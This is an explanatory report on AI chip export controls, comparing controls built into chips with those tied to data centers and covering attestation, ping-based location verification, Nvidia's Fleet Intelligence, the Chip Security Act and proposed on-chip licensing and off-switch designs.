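# Controls that travel with an AI chip versus controls tied to a facility

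## What it means for a control to sit in the chip or in the facility

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for training and running AI models. They are attractive to regulate because they are physical objects that can't be copied and sent around the world as easily as data or software, and because only a handful of companies can make the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China, and several proposed international agreements on AI would also limit who uses such chips and for what.

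Rule-makers must either build a control into the chip, so that it goes wherever the chip goes, or attach it to the data center. A control attached to the data center depends on the company that runs the facility, on inspectors, and on the state where the facility is located.

### The equipment and the people who command it

An AI chip sits on a circuit board in a server and depends on the rest of the server to work. The server's ordinary central processor (CPU) sends work to the chip, and network cards link the server to others. Servers slide into racks, and a data center is a building full of racks with the power, cooling and cabling to run them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a typical recent product, Nvidia's NVL72, which packs 72 chips into one or two racks, four to a tray. Large training runs need many times that number.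 Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train its Llama 3 model, and the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. Staff at such data centers routinely replace faulty parts, which matters for any control that depends on nobody moving the chips.

Four parties have some control over this equipment. The chip maker writes the chip's lowest-level code and holds the keys that make the chip accept it. The operator, the company that runs the data center, chooses the servers' software, opens and closes customers' accounts, and decides who can enter the building. The host state, where the data center is located, can command the operator by law and send police if the operator disobeys. The supplier state, whose export law covers the chip (in practice mostly the United States), may have no officers near the data center, but it decides who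 can buy the next shipment.

In November 2026, several of these powers were used on the same companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued rules requiring an export license for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30 Nvidia also ordered cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to run its monitoring tool. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped customers win approval. A US rule can therefore affect a Malaysian server room through a California company's software, while Malaysian law still governs the room.

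### Firmware, keys and attestation

Firmware is the code that runs a device at its lowest level, and an AI chip needs a lot of it. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each of its chips for management, security and similar tasks. Anyone who administers a server can replace its software, but firmware is harder to replace because many chips have a feature called Secure Boot. When the chip powers up, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's digital signature, and it will not run firmware without one. Some chips also have rollback protection, which blocks a return to older versions. These features let the manufacturer block firmware it has not approved, but someone with access to the server still has to install any new version.

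The signature depends on a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. The private key produces signatures, and the public key can only check them, so the owner can share the public key freely. Controls on AI chips use such pairs to authenticate both the orders sent to a chip and the statements it sends out. For orders, the maker keeps the private key and puts the public key in the chip, so the chip can check that an order is genuine. For statements, the chip holds its own private key and outsiders hold the matching public key, so they can check that a message came from that particular chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the H100's chain of trust begins with keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture.

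Attestation is a signed statement by which a chip proves its identity and the state of its firmware. Nvidia describes how this works in its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. A small program on the server collects measurements from the chip, and a signature based on certificates stored in the chip authenticates them. The program sends the signed measurements to an outside Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values recorded when Nvidia built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. It works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

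A pass means that the chip is genuine and runs the firmware Nvidia expects. It does not establish who is using the chip, or for what. The check also depends on the chip's private key staying secret. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that an owner who read the key could load it onto a second chip, which would then identify itself as the first.

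### The unplugging test

A chip-borne control still works after somebody unplugs the chip and somebody else installs it in another building, because the chip's own circuits, firmware or keys carry it out. A facility-bound control works only while the chip stays in a given data center, under a given operator or within a given state's reach.

In a January report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, outlined a license check inside the chip. A hardened security module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware is valid and, where the rules require one, its operating license is up to date. The operating license is a signed digital message that the chip reads, whereas an export license is a government's permission to ship the chip. This control travels with the chip, because the module makes the same check the next time the chip starts, even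 in another country. In a December report, CNAS (2024) compared such mechanisms with the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and laptops, which allows only legitimate operating systems to run and so makes a stolen device less useful.

A guard at the door is a facility control, because the guard protects a chip only while it is in the building. During that time, the guard may protect it better than an on-chip license check, since a guard can stop someone from physically tampering with the chip, which a license check cannot do.

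A monitoring program on the server is already in wide use, but it is hard to classify as either kind of control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center chips and that its records feed BIS audits. When someone removes one of those chips, the signing key goes with it, but the program stays on the old server. The new owner could install the program and the chip would attest as before, but a smuggler has no reason to do that. The removal leaves a gap in the old data center's inventory, which is useful only if someone notices it and asks questions.

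The words "somebody else" in the test matter here. The program keeps reporting if an operator moves a whole server to another of its own sites, but it stops when the chip passes to someone who does not want the program. Fleet Intelligence is therefore best understood as a facility-bound control that uses a key carried in the chip. Nvidia first announced the software as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and now requires it for certain cloud companies. The requirement doesn't make the control chip-bound, because it binds only those companies, and a later holder of the chip may never have dealt with Nvidia.

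A control built into hardware does not necessarily travel with the chip either. O'Gara and colleagues use the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" to cover network cards and switches as well as the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne like the network card as a place for a checking processor, partly because operators can swap in a card from a different manufacturer. But this also means an owner can remove the card. A control in the card stays with the chip after a move only if the two cannot be separated, for example because a sealed enclosure holds both or because the chip will not run without the card it is paired with. Petrie and Aarne note that such an enclosure could hold one chip, a board, a tray or an entire rack. The test then applies to everything inside the enclosure as a unit.

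Lawmakers have not separated the two kinds of control. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in November 2026 as part of the annual defense bill, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which defines the term to include software, firmware, hardware and periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among these, so it could accept audits instead of a feature built into the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists "company attestations" among the options, meaning declarations by a company that involve no chip or cryptographic key.

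### Reporting, proving and stopping

A control's location is separate from its function. A control can report information that the recipient has to take on trust, prove something with evidence that would be hard to fake, or stop the chip from working or a person from using it. Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into nearly the same categories, which are monitoring, verification and enforcement, and each category includes both chip and facility controls.

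| Function | Chip-borne example | Facility-bound example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | A counter in the chip that logs how much computing it has done | A cloud company's billing records, or the building's power meter |
| Proving | Attestation of the chip's identity and firmware | An inspector who opens the racks and reads the serial numbers |
| Stopping | A license check that halts the chip | An operator who suspends a customer's account |

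A control that performs one of these functions does not necessarily perform the others, though people often assume it does. Petrie and Aarne describe software on a server's CPU, backed by keys in the hardware, that can produce a record of a training run that is very hard to falsify. This software cannot prevent the developer from switching it off and running a different job. Conversely, a guard can turn away an intruder without leaving any evidence that would convince a foreign government.

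The controls in the two columns are also at very different stages of readiness. Ansari rates billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection and account suspension as deployable now. On the chip side, attestation exists commercially, but Ansari judges that a version able to withstand a hostile state still needs research. The H100 already contains counters for its own activity, though Nvidia made them for debugging and an owner can access them through the firmware. Hardware off-switches and metering that an owner could not tamper with also need research and development. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement on Nvidia's blog, Reber says that the company's chips contain no kill switches and should not. He calls a hardwired switch a permanent flaw beyond the user's control, and contrasts it with optional software that the user manages. Fleet Intelligence is consistent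 with his position in one respect, since it only reads data from the chip and cannot change how the chip runs. But it is less clearly optional now that Nvidia requires some customers to run it.

### What a chip-borne control still needs from outside

Almost all serious designs for a control inside the chip also depend on people or equipment outside it. Attestation needs a verifier who holds the reference values. Location verification, which checks where a chip is after its sale, needs trusted servers at known places to time the chip's replies. A usage license expires after a set amount of work, so it needs an issuer who holds the signing key and repeatedly renews the license.

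*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through a chip, each of which checks for a current authorization. This goes about as far as any design has in building a control into the chip itself. The chip still has to send out about 10 kilobytes of one-time random numbers, which tie each authorization to a particular request. The paper acknowledges that even this small message may worry operators who keep their data centers off the internet to prevent data from leaving.

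A control built into a chip travels with it but still relies on contact with an outside party, and the effect of losing contact depends on the type of control. If an attestation fails to arrive, the verifier learns that something may be wrong, but the chip keeps computing. A chip that doesn't receive a license renewal uses up its remaining allowance and then halts or slows down, whether the cause was a smuggler, a severed cable or a dispute between governments. The holder of the signing key therefore has power over machines in other countries, and Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable when a single foreign authority holds the key. Facility-bound controls depend on others more visibly, since they need an operator who cooperates and a host state that lets inspectors in.

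### Four events that pull the two kinds apart

Whether a control sits in the chip or in the facility makes little difference while the operator is honest, the host state is friendly, and conditions are stable. The location matters when one of four events occurs, each of which changes something different.

Resale gives the chip a new holder and usually a new address, with or without the supplier state's permission. This is the unplugging test in practice, and the form that most worries the United States is smuggling. In remote rental, by contrast, the chip stays in its rack while a customer in another country uses it over the internet, so the chip can pass a control that checks only its location and firmware.

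In a seizure the chip also stays where it is, but the host state takes over the building, the guards, the servers and the operator's passwords. A facility-bound control may then be run by the party it was meant to restrain. To try to defeat a control built into the chip, the state would have physical possession of the chip, a laboratory and plenty of time.

Verifying an international agreement doesn't require chips to move or change hands. A state runs its own chips in its own data centers and has to convince a rival that it is keeping its word. Even the chip maker's signature is less convincing here, because the maker is a company under one side's law. Petrie and Aarne observe that there may be no one all the parties would trust to look that deeply into their AI programs.

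## Chips that report where they are

A supplier state that approves a shipment of chips to Malaysia will want to know a year later whether they are still there. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to customers abroad. These methods catch smugglers but also miss a great deal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of H100 chips) had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, a wide range that shows how hard it is to follow chips after they are sold.

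GPS works badly inside data centers, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared several methods and found that timing a chip's replies over the internet gives a position that is less precise than GPS but harder to fake. Most proposals since then have used timing.

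### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification starts at a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The landmark generates a random number (the challenge), sends it to the chip and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its stored private key and returns the signature. When the signature arrives, the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key. A valid signature shows that the chip, or something else that holds its key, received this number and replied within the measured time.

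No signal travels faster than light, so the measured time limits how far away the chip can be. The signal has to go out and come back, which halves the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 150 km between the landmark and the chip. In ordinary optical fiber, light travels only about 200 km per millisecond, which reduces that distance to about 100 km.

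Suppose an operator claims that a chip is near Singapore, and a landmark in the city gets the chip's reply 2 ms after sending it a message. The chip can be at most 300 km away, and it is probably within 200 km, since the message almost certainly went by fiber. It therefore can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. The 5,200 km round trip would take at least 17 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum and 26 ms in a perfectly straight fiber. It would take longer in real cables, which follow coastlines and pass through switching equipment.

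A cheater can lengthen this delay but can't shorten it. Someone with a smuggled chip in Shenzhen might put a relay computer in Singapore to receive the landmark's challenge. But the relay doesn't have the chip's key, so it has to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, and the reply still includes the 17 ms delay. Replaying old replies doesn't work either, because each challenge contains a new number that an old signature doesn't cover. Adding delay is easy but works against the cheater. Holding a reply back for 50 ms raises the limit on the chip's distance from the landmark by 7,500 km, so the reply no longer rules out China or most other places.

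The relay would work if it held a copy of the key. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by physical quirks of their hardware instead of by a key, because an adversary with physical access might extract it.

The fiber figure gives a smaller circle around the landmark, but it is secure only if the cheat uses ordinary fiber. Microwave links and hollow-core fiber carry signals at nearly the vacuum speed, so a chip with such a connection could be 50% farther away than the fiber figure suggests. The 150 km figure is based on the vacuum speed, so it holds whatever equipment the cheat uses.

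The landmark's measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign, so a chip that needs 1 ms to produce its signature adds 150 km to the distance limit. A verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but then anyone who made the chip sign faster could keep it somewhat beyond the calculated limit without being detected. The safe choice is to subtract nothing and accept a larger circle.

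### How precise the answer needs to be

An export rule usually asks whether a chip is in a forbidden country, and the precision needed depends on how close the border is. *AI compute governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the distance to the controlled border to calculate the longest reply time that would still place the chip on the permitted side. Singapore is roughly 1,900 km from Hainan, the large island off China's southern coast, so any reply that reaches a landmark in Singapore in under about 12 ms rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply in under 1 ms, including the time the chip spends signing.

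Telling neighboring countries apart can be harder still. Data centers in Johor, in southern Malaysia, are a few dozen kilometers from Singapore, and a 2 ms reply could come from either country. This matters little if the concern is chips reaching China, but more if the export license names a particular building.

Ordinary internet traffic is also much slower than physics allows. *AI compute governance* reports delays measured in September 2024 from the Fraser Valley in British Columbia to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud servers. Amazon's servers replied several times faster than Microsoft's, which took so long that, judging by the delay alone, they could have been across the Pacific. A slow connection can therefore make it impossible to confirm that a chip is where it should be, even when it is. The remedy is to use several landmarks close to the chips. Each delay places the chip within a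 circle around one landmark, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

Engineers have already demonstrated the method on H100 AI chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). Better evidence on accuracy comes from research on ordinary internet computers, which predates the debate about chips. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes two systems in which trusted machines time a computer's replies to check that it is inside a stated region. One purpose was to assure customers of a server's location before a sensitive transaction. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) located machines to within 100 km over a large fraction of the area it tested. Its accuracy stayed above 95% when a minority of the timing machines were dishonest and exaggerated the distances.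 Results improved with more timing machines, spread over more directions and more internet providers.

An error of 100 km is small enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen. AI chips in working data centers might not be located as accurately, because they sit behind firewalls and private networks, unlike a test machine on the open internet.

### Pings compared with inspectors

The fullest comparison of pings with other methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They consider five kinds of method: in-person inspection, inspection of chips that owners mail in, video inspection, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings, and estimates based on which networks a chip connects to. They judge each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspection and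 pings meet all four criteria. The others fall short on security, as Feldgoise told Tavenner, and some also fail on verifiability or accuracy.

The team compared visits and pings in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This result depends on the detection rates the team assumed, but its direction is unsurprising, because an inspector must travel to each data center, while a landmark can challenge another thousand chips at very little cost. The advantage of pings grows as more chips go abroad.

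CSET therefore favors a central ping system, with inspectors to follow up its leads. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". According to *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critical commentary from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, the CSET design needs between 39 and 500 landmark servers around the world. IAPS was more optimistic in 2024, estimating that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Even the full $1 million would provide only about $26,000 per server for 39 servers, or $2,000 per server for 500, to cover equipment, connection, protection and staff for the whole period.

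CSET wants one central body to be responsible for knowing where every chip should be and checking that it is there, however often the chip changes hands. If each buyer keeps its own records, nobody may be tracking a chip that has passed through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. The central body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest such as a chip maker checking on its own customers.

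CSET concludes that location verification would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but has significant shortcomings that people debating it have neglected. In its commentary, R Street highlights two weaknesses that CSET acknowledges: chips can lose their connection, and some of the chips under export control lack the secure area needed for a signed reply.

### What a reply leaves open, and what silence leaves open

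A good reply is strong evidence that the chip's key was inside the circle at the moment the landmark sent its challenge. A missing reply is much weaker evidence, because the chip may be in Shenzhen, or it may be switched off, broken, behind a new firewall or still in its box. IAPS's 2026 report *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Distributors can also divert chips most easily at these stages.

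A smuggler has good reason to keep a chip silent and can do so without any skill by blocking the landmark's messages. A ping system therefore usually reveals smuggling when a chip stops responding from where it should be, rather than by locating the chip somewhere else. Someone then has to go and look.

Some legitimate operators keep data centers that do sensitive work off the internet, so no landmark can reach the chips inside. Supporters of the Chip Security Act propose audits for these sites. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which systems in the same installation regularly check that their neighbors are still present. This shows that the systems are together, though not where they are. A thief would have to move all of them to avoid notice, but someone outside the site still has to receive the results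 of the checks.

Location reporting also doesn't stop anyone from using a chip in a forbidden country, because the chip keeps computing at full speed after the landmark has logged its position. Enforcement is up to BIS, whose resources Transformer calls extremely constrained. More leads are useful if BIS can choose the best ones, but it would still have no more investigators to pursue them.

A chip's location also doesn't identify its user. IAPS separates three things that a supplier state might want to verify: where the chip ends up, who has access to it, and what they use it for. Pings address only the first. If a company in Shenzhen rents a chip in Johor over the internet, the chip will still answer a nearby landmark promptly and with a valid signature.

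### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The closest commercial equivalent is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia now requires some cloud companies outside the United States to run. The service became public in December 2025, when Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed software to estimate which country its chips were running in. According to TechInformed, Nvidia had shown the feature privately to customers and planned to make it optional. Customers would install a program that collected data from the chips, and the time it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers would indicate their rough location. In its own statement, Nvidia described the service as a way for operators to monitor the health and inventory of all their AI chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

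PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* reports that the software uses the chips' confidential computing features. Confidential computing keeps data and keys in a protected area, often called a trusted execution environment, which the rest of the server's software can't read. Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was considering options for the older Hopper and Ampere generations, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech*. Fleet Intelligence's attestation check still excludes Hopper, although the ping demonstration used an H100, which is a Hopper chip. That suggests the older hardware can do more, and that the obstacle is engineering effort or Nvidia's priorities.

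The chip signs firmware measurements for Fleet Intelligence, but a signed measurement doesn't by itself show where the chip is. A timed reply can locate the chip only if the reply carries the chip's signature on a fresh challenge. If Nvidia's servers time only the program's ordinary traffic, they locate the computer the program runs on. That is enough when an honest operator has the computer and the chip in the same building. But a dishonest operator could keep the program in Singapore and pass on signed measurements from a chip elsewhere, because the servers wouldn't be timing the signature.

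Because Fleet Intelligence is tied to a facility, a resold chip also stops reporting unless its new owner installs the program. The central register that CSET proposes would handle resale better, because the body keeping it would still expect the missing chip to report, whereas Nvidia can expect reports only from chips whose operators have enrolled them.

A more thorough ping system could put the signing code in one of three places, which CSET compares and R Street Institute summarizes:

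| Where the signing code sits | Cost and security | What happens when someone moves the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the server | Cheapest and least secure | The code stays behind with the old server |
| Firmware on the chip | Between the other two, and CSET's choice | The code goes with the chip unless the new holder can replace it |
| The chip's circuits | Most secure, but too late for chips already sold | The code goes with the chip permanently |

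Location verification travels with a chip only in part. If the ability to answer a location challenge is built into the chip's firmware or circuits, any later holder will have a chip that can prove where it is. But that holder also controls the network connection, and can stop the challenge from reaching the chip.

### The Chip Security Act

The main U.S. attempt to make location checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Cotton's version would require high-performance chips to have security mechanisms before export, possibly including regular check-ins with a server, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text on March 26, 2026, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

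The March text doesn't require pings, since the Commerce Department could accept audits at the customer's site instead. Rehman counts about four options, any one of which would be enough. Commerce has to require only what is practicable, using techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. In *The Chip Security Act* (2026), ASF and GeoComply expect pings to be the main method, but GeoComply sells location checks and has an interest in that outcome.

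Between the two versions the committee also roughly doubled the deadlines, as Rehman's comparison shows:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion and tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
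| Stronger mechanisms in new exports | Commerce "shall" require those it finds appropriate | Commerce "may" require them, within two years of the assessment |

If Commerce used all the time available, stronger mechanisms could arrive four years after enactment, though the department could move faster.

Under the reporting rule in the March text, the duty to inform BIS begins when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. The duty does not depend on evidence of smuggling. If Commerce chose pings, a chip that stayed silent past that period would therefore have to be reported. This is sensible because it removes the advantage of disconnecting a chip. It could also produce many reports about broken equipment, and the rule's value depends on how long a "reasonable time" is.

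Rehman objects that the audit option's "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator with notice could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. BISI notes that an operator can also pass an audit by filling the racks with non-working replica servers while the real chips run elsewhere. A signed ping would expose the replicas, because they have no key to sign with. The two methods work better together, but the March text would let Commerce choose only one.

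The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes a clause from the earlier text that bars kill switches, which would shut a chip down, and geofencing, which would disable it outside a permitted area. With that clause, the Act would require reports and proof from chips or their owners without giving anyone the power to stop a chip. Critics who describe location checks as remote control are therefore objecting to something the earlier bill excluded.

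The Act's best chance of passage is the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress almost always passes. On June 28, Huizenga (2026), a representative from Michigan, offered a chip security amendment to the House version. It would have Commerce, on the day the law took effect, begin assessing ways to verify whether anyone had illegally diverted a chip "or accessed" it. The words "or accessed" would extend the assessment to remote use, which no ping can detect. In mid-July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Chip Security Act would go into the Senate's version along with two other bills on AI chips and chip-making equipment.

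Beijing objected within days (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In Washington, Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the three bills, while three conservative groups, including American Compass, were urging House leaders to keep them in the final text. By late November, members of both parties in Congress were pressuring Nvidia, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. The Act was still not law. On November 18, Rehman described it as under negotiation and expected the final text of the defense bill in December.

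### Objections from industry and security critics

The chip industry says publicly that the mandate may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a cosponsor of the bill, gave *MIT Technology Review* a different account in November. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that when Foster raised technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." He added that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions about his account.

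Foster's recollection is weak evidence by itself because he wants the bill to pass, but it is consistent with what Nvidia has done. Nvidia built software that estimates which country a chip is in and now requires some customers to run it, so the company can't easily argue that the basic idea is infeasible. AI Frontiers adds that the chips already contain the hardware they need to communicate, so a firmware update should be enough. It is fairer to call the idea "untested", because a demonstration on H100s doesn't show that a worldwide system could handle millions of chips, unreliable networks and owners who are trying to deceive it.

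Nvidia has also argued that location checks are not foolproof. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software and firmware are easier to fool than a tamper-proof mechanism in the chip's circuits, which would need much more research. But it argues that the operator of a large data center would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is persuasive if each chip takes separate work, as extracting a key from hardware probably would, but less so if the weakness is in software, where one successful method can be copied to every machine with almost no effort.

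A commentary from the R Street Institute raises a different worry, that the tracking system could make honest owners' chips less secure. The trusted execution environment is meant to protect data from everything around it, and the commentary argues that connecting it to the network for location checks would give attackers a way in. Attackers could also target the landmark servers, either by flooding them with traffic until they fail or by tampering with network delays.

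The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location software would not let anyone see the models, data or computations on a chip, and that companies like Nvidia already collect far more invasive data about their customers. That addresses privacy but doesn't fully answer R Street, which worries that an intruder could exploit a flaw in the new code, whatever the code is for. A better reply is that chips with attestation already send signed statements out of the protected area, and the server can relay a location reply the same way without connecting that area directly to the internet. According to The Decoder, Reuters' experts also thought location checks were possible without compromising the chip's security. R Street's claim that the change would defeat the whole purpose of the protected area is too strong. Its point about the landmarks is harder to dismiss, because an attack that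 disabled them would make every chip look missing at once and give smugglers some cover.

The remaining objection is commercial. CSIS warns that embedded tracking may push buyers toward chip makers outside the United States. China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its products, which Nvidia denies having. Supporters of the bill, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in its 2026 case for it, answer that companies would do the checking, not the US government. That may not reassure foreign buyers, since the company would have to report failures to BIS. How many buyers would leave depends on what else they can buy. A host state that distrusts American software may still prefer an inspector it can see and expel.

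## Chips that stop working without permission

A chip keeps computing at full speed even if a smuggler blocks its location check. Several designs would change this by making the chip depend on a usage license that an outside issuer has to keep renewing. Without a current license, the chip would slow down or halt, wherever it was and whoever held it.

### Offline licensing

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that existing chips could receive as a firmware update. A regulator issues each license as a small file containing a chip's ID number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with its private key, and the chip's firmware holds the matching public key. When the owner loads the file, the chip does the following:

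1. It checks the regulator's signature.
2. It compares the chip ID in the license with its own.
3. It checks that the license number is higher than any it has used before.
4. It records the new number permanently and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. It counts the meter down as it runs. At zero it halts and looks for another license.

A license copied to a second chip fails because its ID doesn't match that chip. An old license fails because its number is no longer higher than the last one used. Editing the ID or the number breaks the signature, and only the regulator can make a new one. The scheme is "offline" because a license is a file that someone can carry by hand to a chip with no internet connection.

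Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At 1.5 to 2 billion cycles per second, that is six to eight days of continuous use. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the count closely tracks running time. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a chip could meter, including energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory. Metering several at once would make tampering easier to spot, because the readings would no longer match.

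An owner who could restore the chip's record of used license numbers to an earlier state could use the same license again. Petrie proposes storing the record in fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but never restore. Chips with rollback protection may already use fuses to remember the oldest firmware they will accept. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license burned one fuse, 100 fuses would support weekly licenses for less than two years, so a regulator might have to issue longer ones.

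Petrie offers a fallback for chips without secure memory. The chip generates a random one-time number when it starts, and the owner sends that number to the regulator, who signs an authorization that includes it. An old authorization fails because the chip has since generated a different number. The chip doesn't need to store past licenses, but it needs a new authorization from the regulator every time it starts.

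According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 has Secure Boot and rollback protection, and Petrie infers from this that it has the secure memory the main design needs. But the update does nothing until an owner installs it and raises the minimum firmware version, which stops the older, unrestricted firmware from running. Someone with a smuggled H100 in Shenzhen has no reason to do either. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of future chip purchases or of the warranty. That could persuade a large cloud company, but it would have little effect on a buyer who already relies on smugglers.

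### Thousands of locks on one chip

A firmware check is also a single point of failure, since an attacker who gets past it can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, also by Petrie, proposes thousands of separate security blocks to avoid this. Each block controls a simple but essential piece of ordinary logic, such as a switch that sends data left or right, and stops that piece when the block's own allowance runs out. A few faulty pieces are enough to spoil a calculation, so an attacker would have to defeat most or all of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them.

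To renew its license, each block generates a new random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner passes to the license issuer. The issuer signs a license for that number, and the block checks the signature before adding to its allowance. Even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance that a new number would match an old one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>, so saving old licenses for reuse is pointless. The block contains only the issuer's public key, so it has no secret for an attacker to read out.

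The blocks would take up little of the chip. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which the paper rounds up to 40,000 per block. The calculation for 10,000 blocks is:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of an H100's transistors

The arithmetic is right, but the budget of 40,000 may be too low. Ansari calls it tight once a designer adds protection against attacks that measure a circuit's power use or disturb its voltage. Smartcards and payment terminals need considerable extra circuitry for such protection. Still, blocks three times as large would take only 1.5% of the chip, so space is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Fitting thousands of blocks into the layout without slowing the chip could be harder, and only the chip's designer can do it.

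### What each renewal sends out

Each one-time number takes 16 bytes, so a chip with 1,000 blocks would send 16 kilobytes per renewal, and one with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. The paper's estimate of about 10 kilobytes therefore fits a chip with somewhat fewer than 1,000 blocks. A site with 100,000 chips of 1,000 blocks each would send 1.6 gigabytes per renewal.

An operator that keeps a site off the internet has good reason to worry that the file of one-time numbers sent out for each renewal could carry stolen data. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so someone inspecting the file couldn't tell whether it contained real one-time numbers or encrypted pieces of a stolen AI model. With two renewals a day, a thief who had corrupted the logic that collects the numbers would need about ten months to send out a one-terabyte model, but a list of passwords would fit in one chip's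 share of a single renewal.

Petrie's numbered licenses avoid most of this problem, because the operator sends out only a list of chip IDs and can carry the licenses in by hand. Nvidia already lets customers do something similar with its commercial software, by manually uploading licenses to a server on their own premises with no connection to Nvidia. A security-block system could also keep its random numbers inside the building if the issuer put a signing device there, but the operator would then have physical access to the device holding the signing key.

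### Region locking

Region locking makes a chip's operation depend on where it is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes chips that deactivate or limit themselves after moving to an unauthorized area. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the United States could deactivate chips that reached a forbidden country, it might let companies keep selling to third countries that smugglers route chips through.

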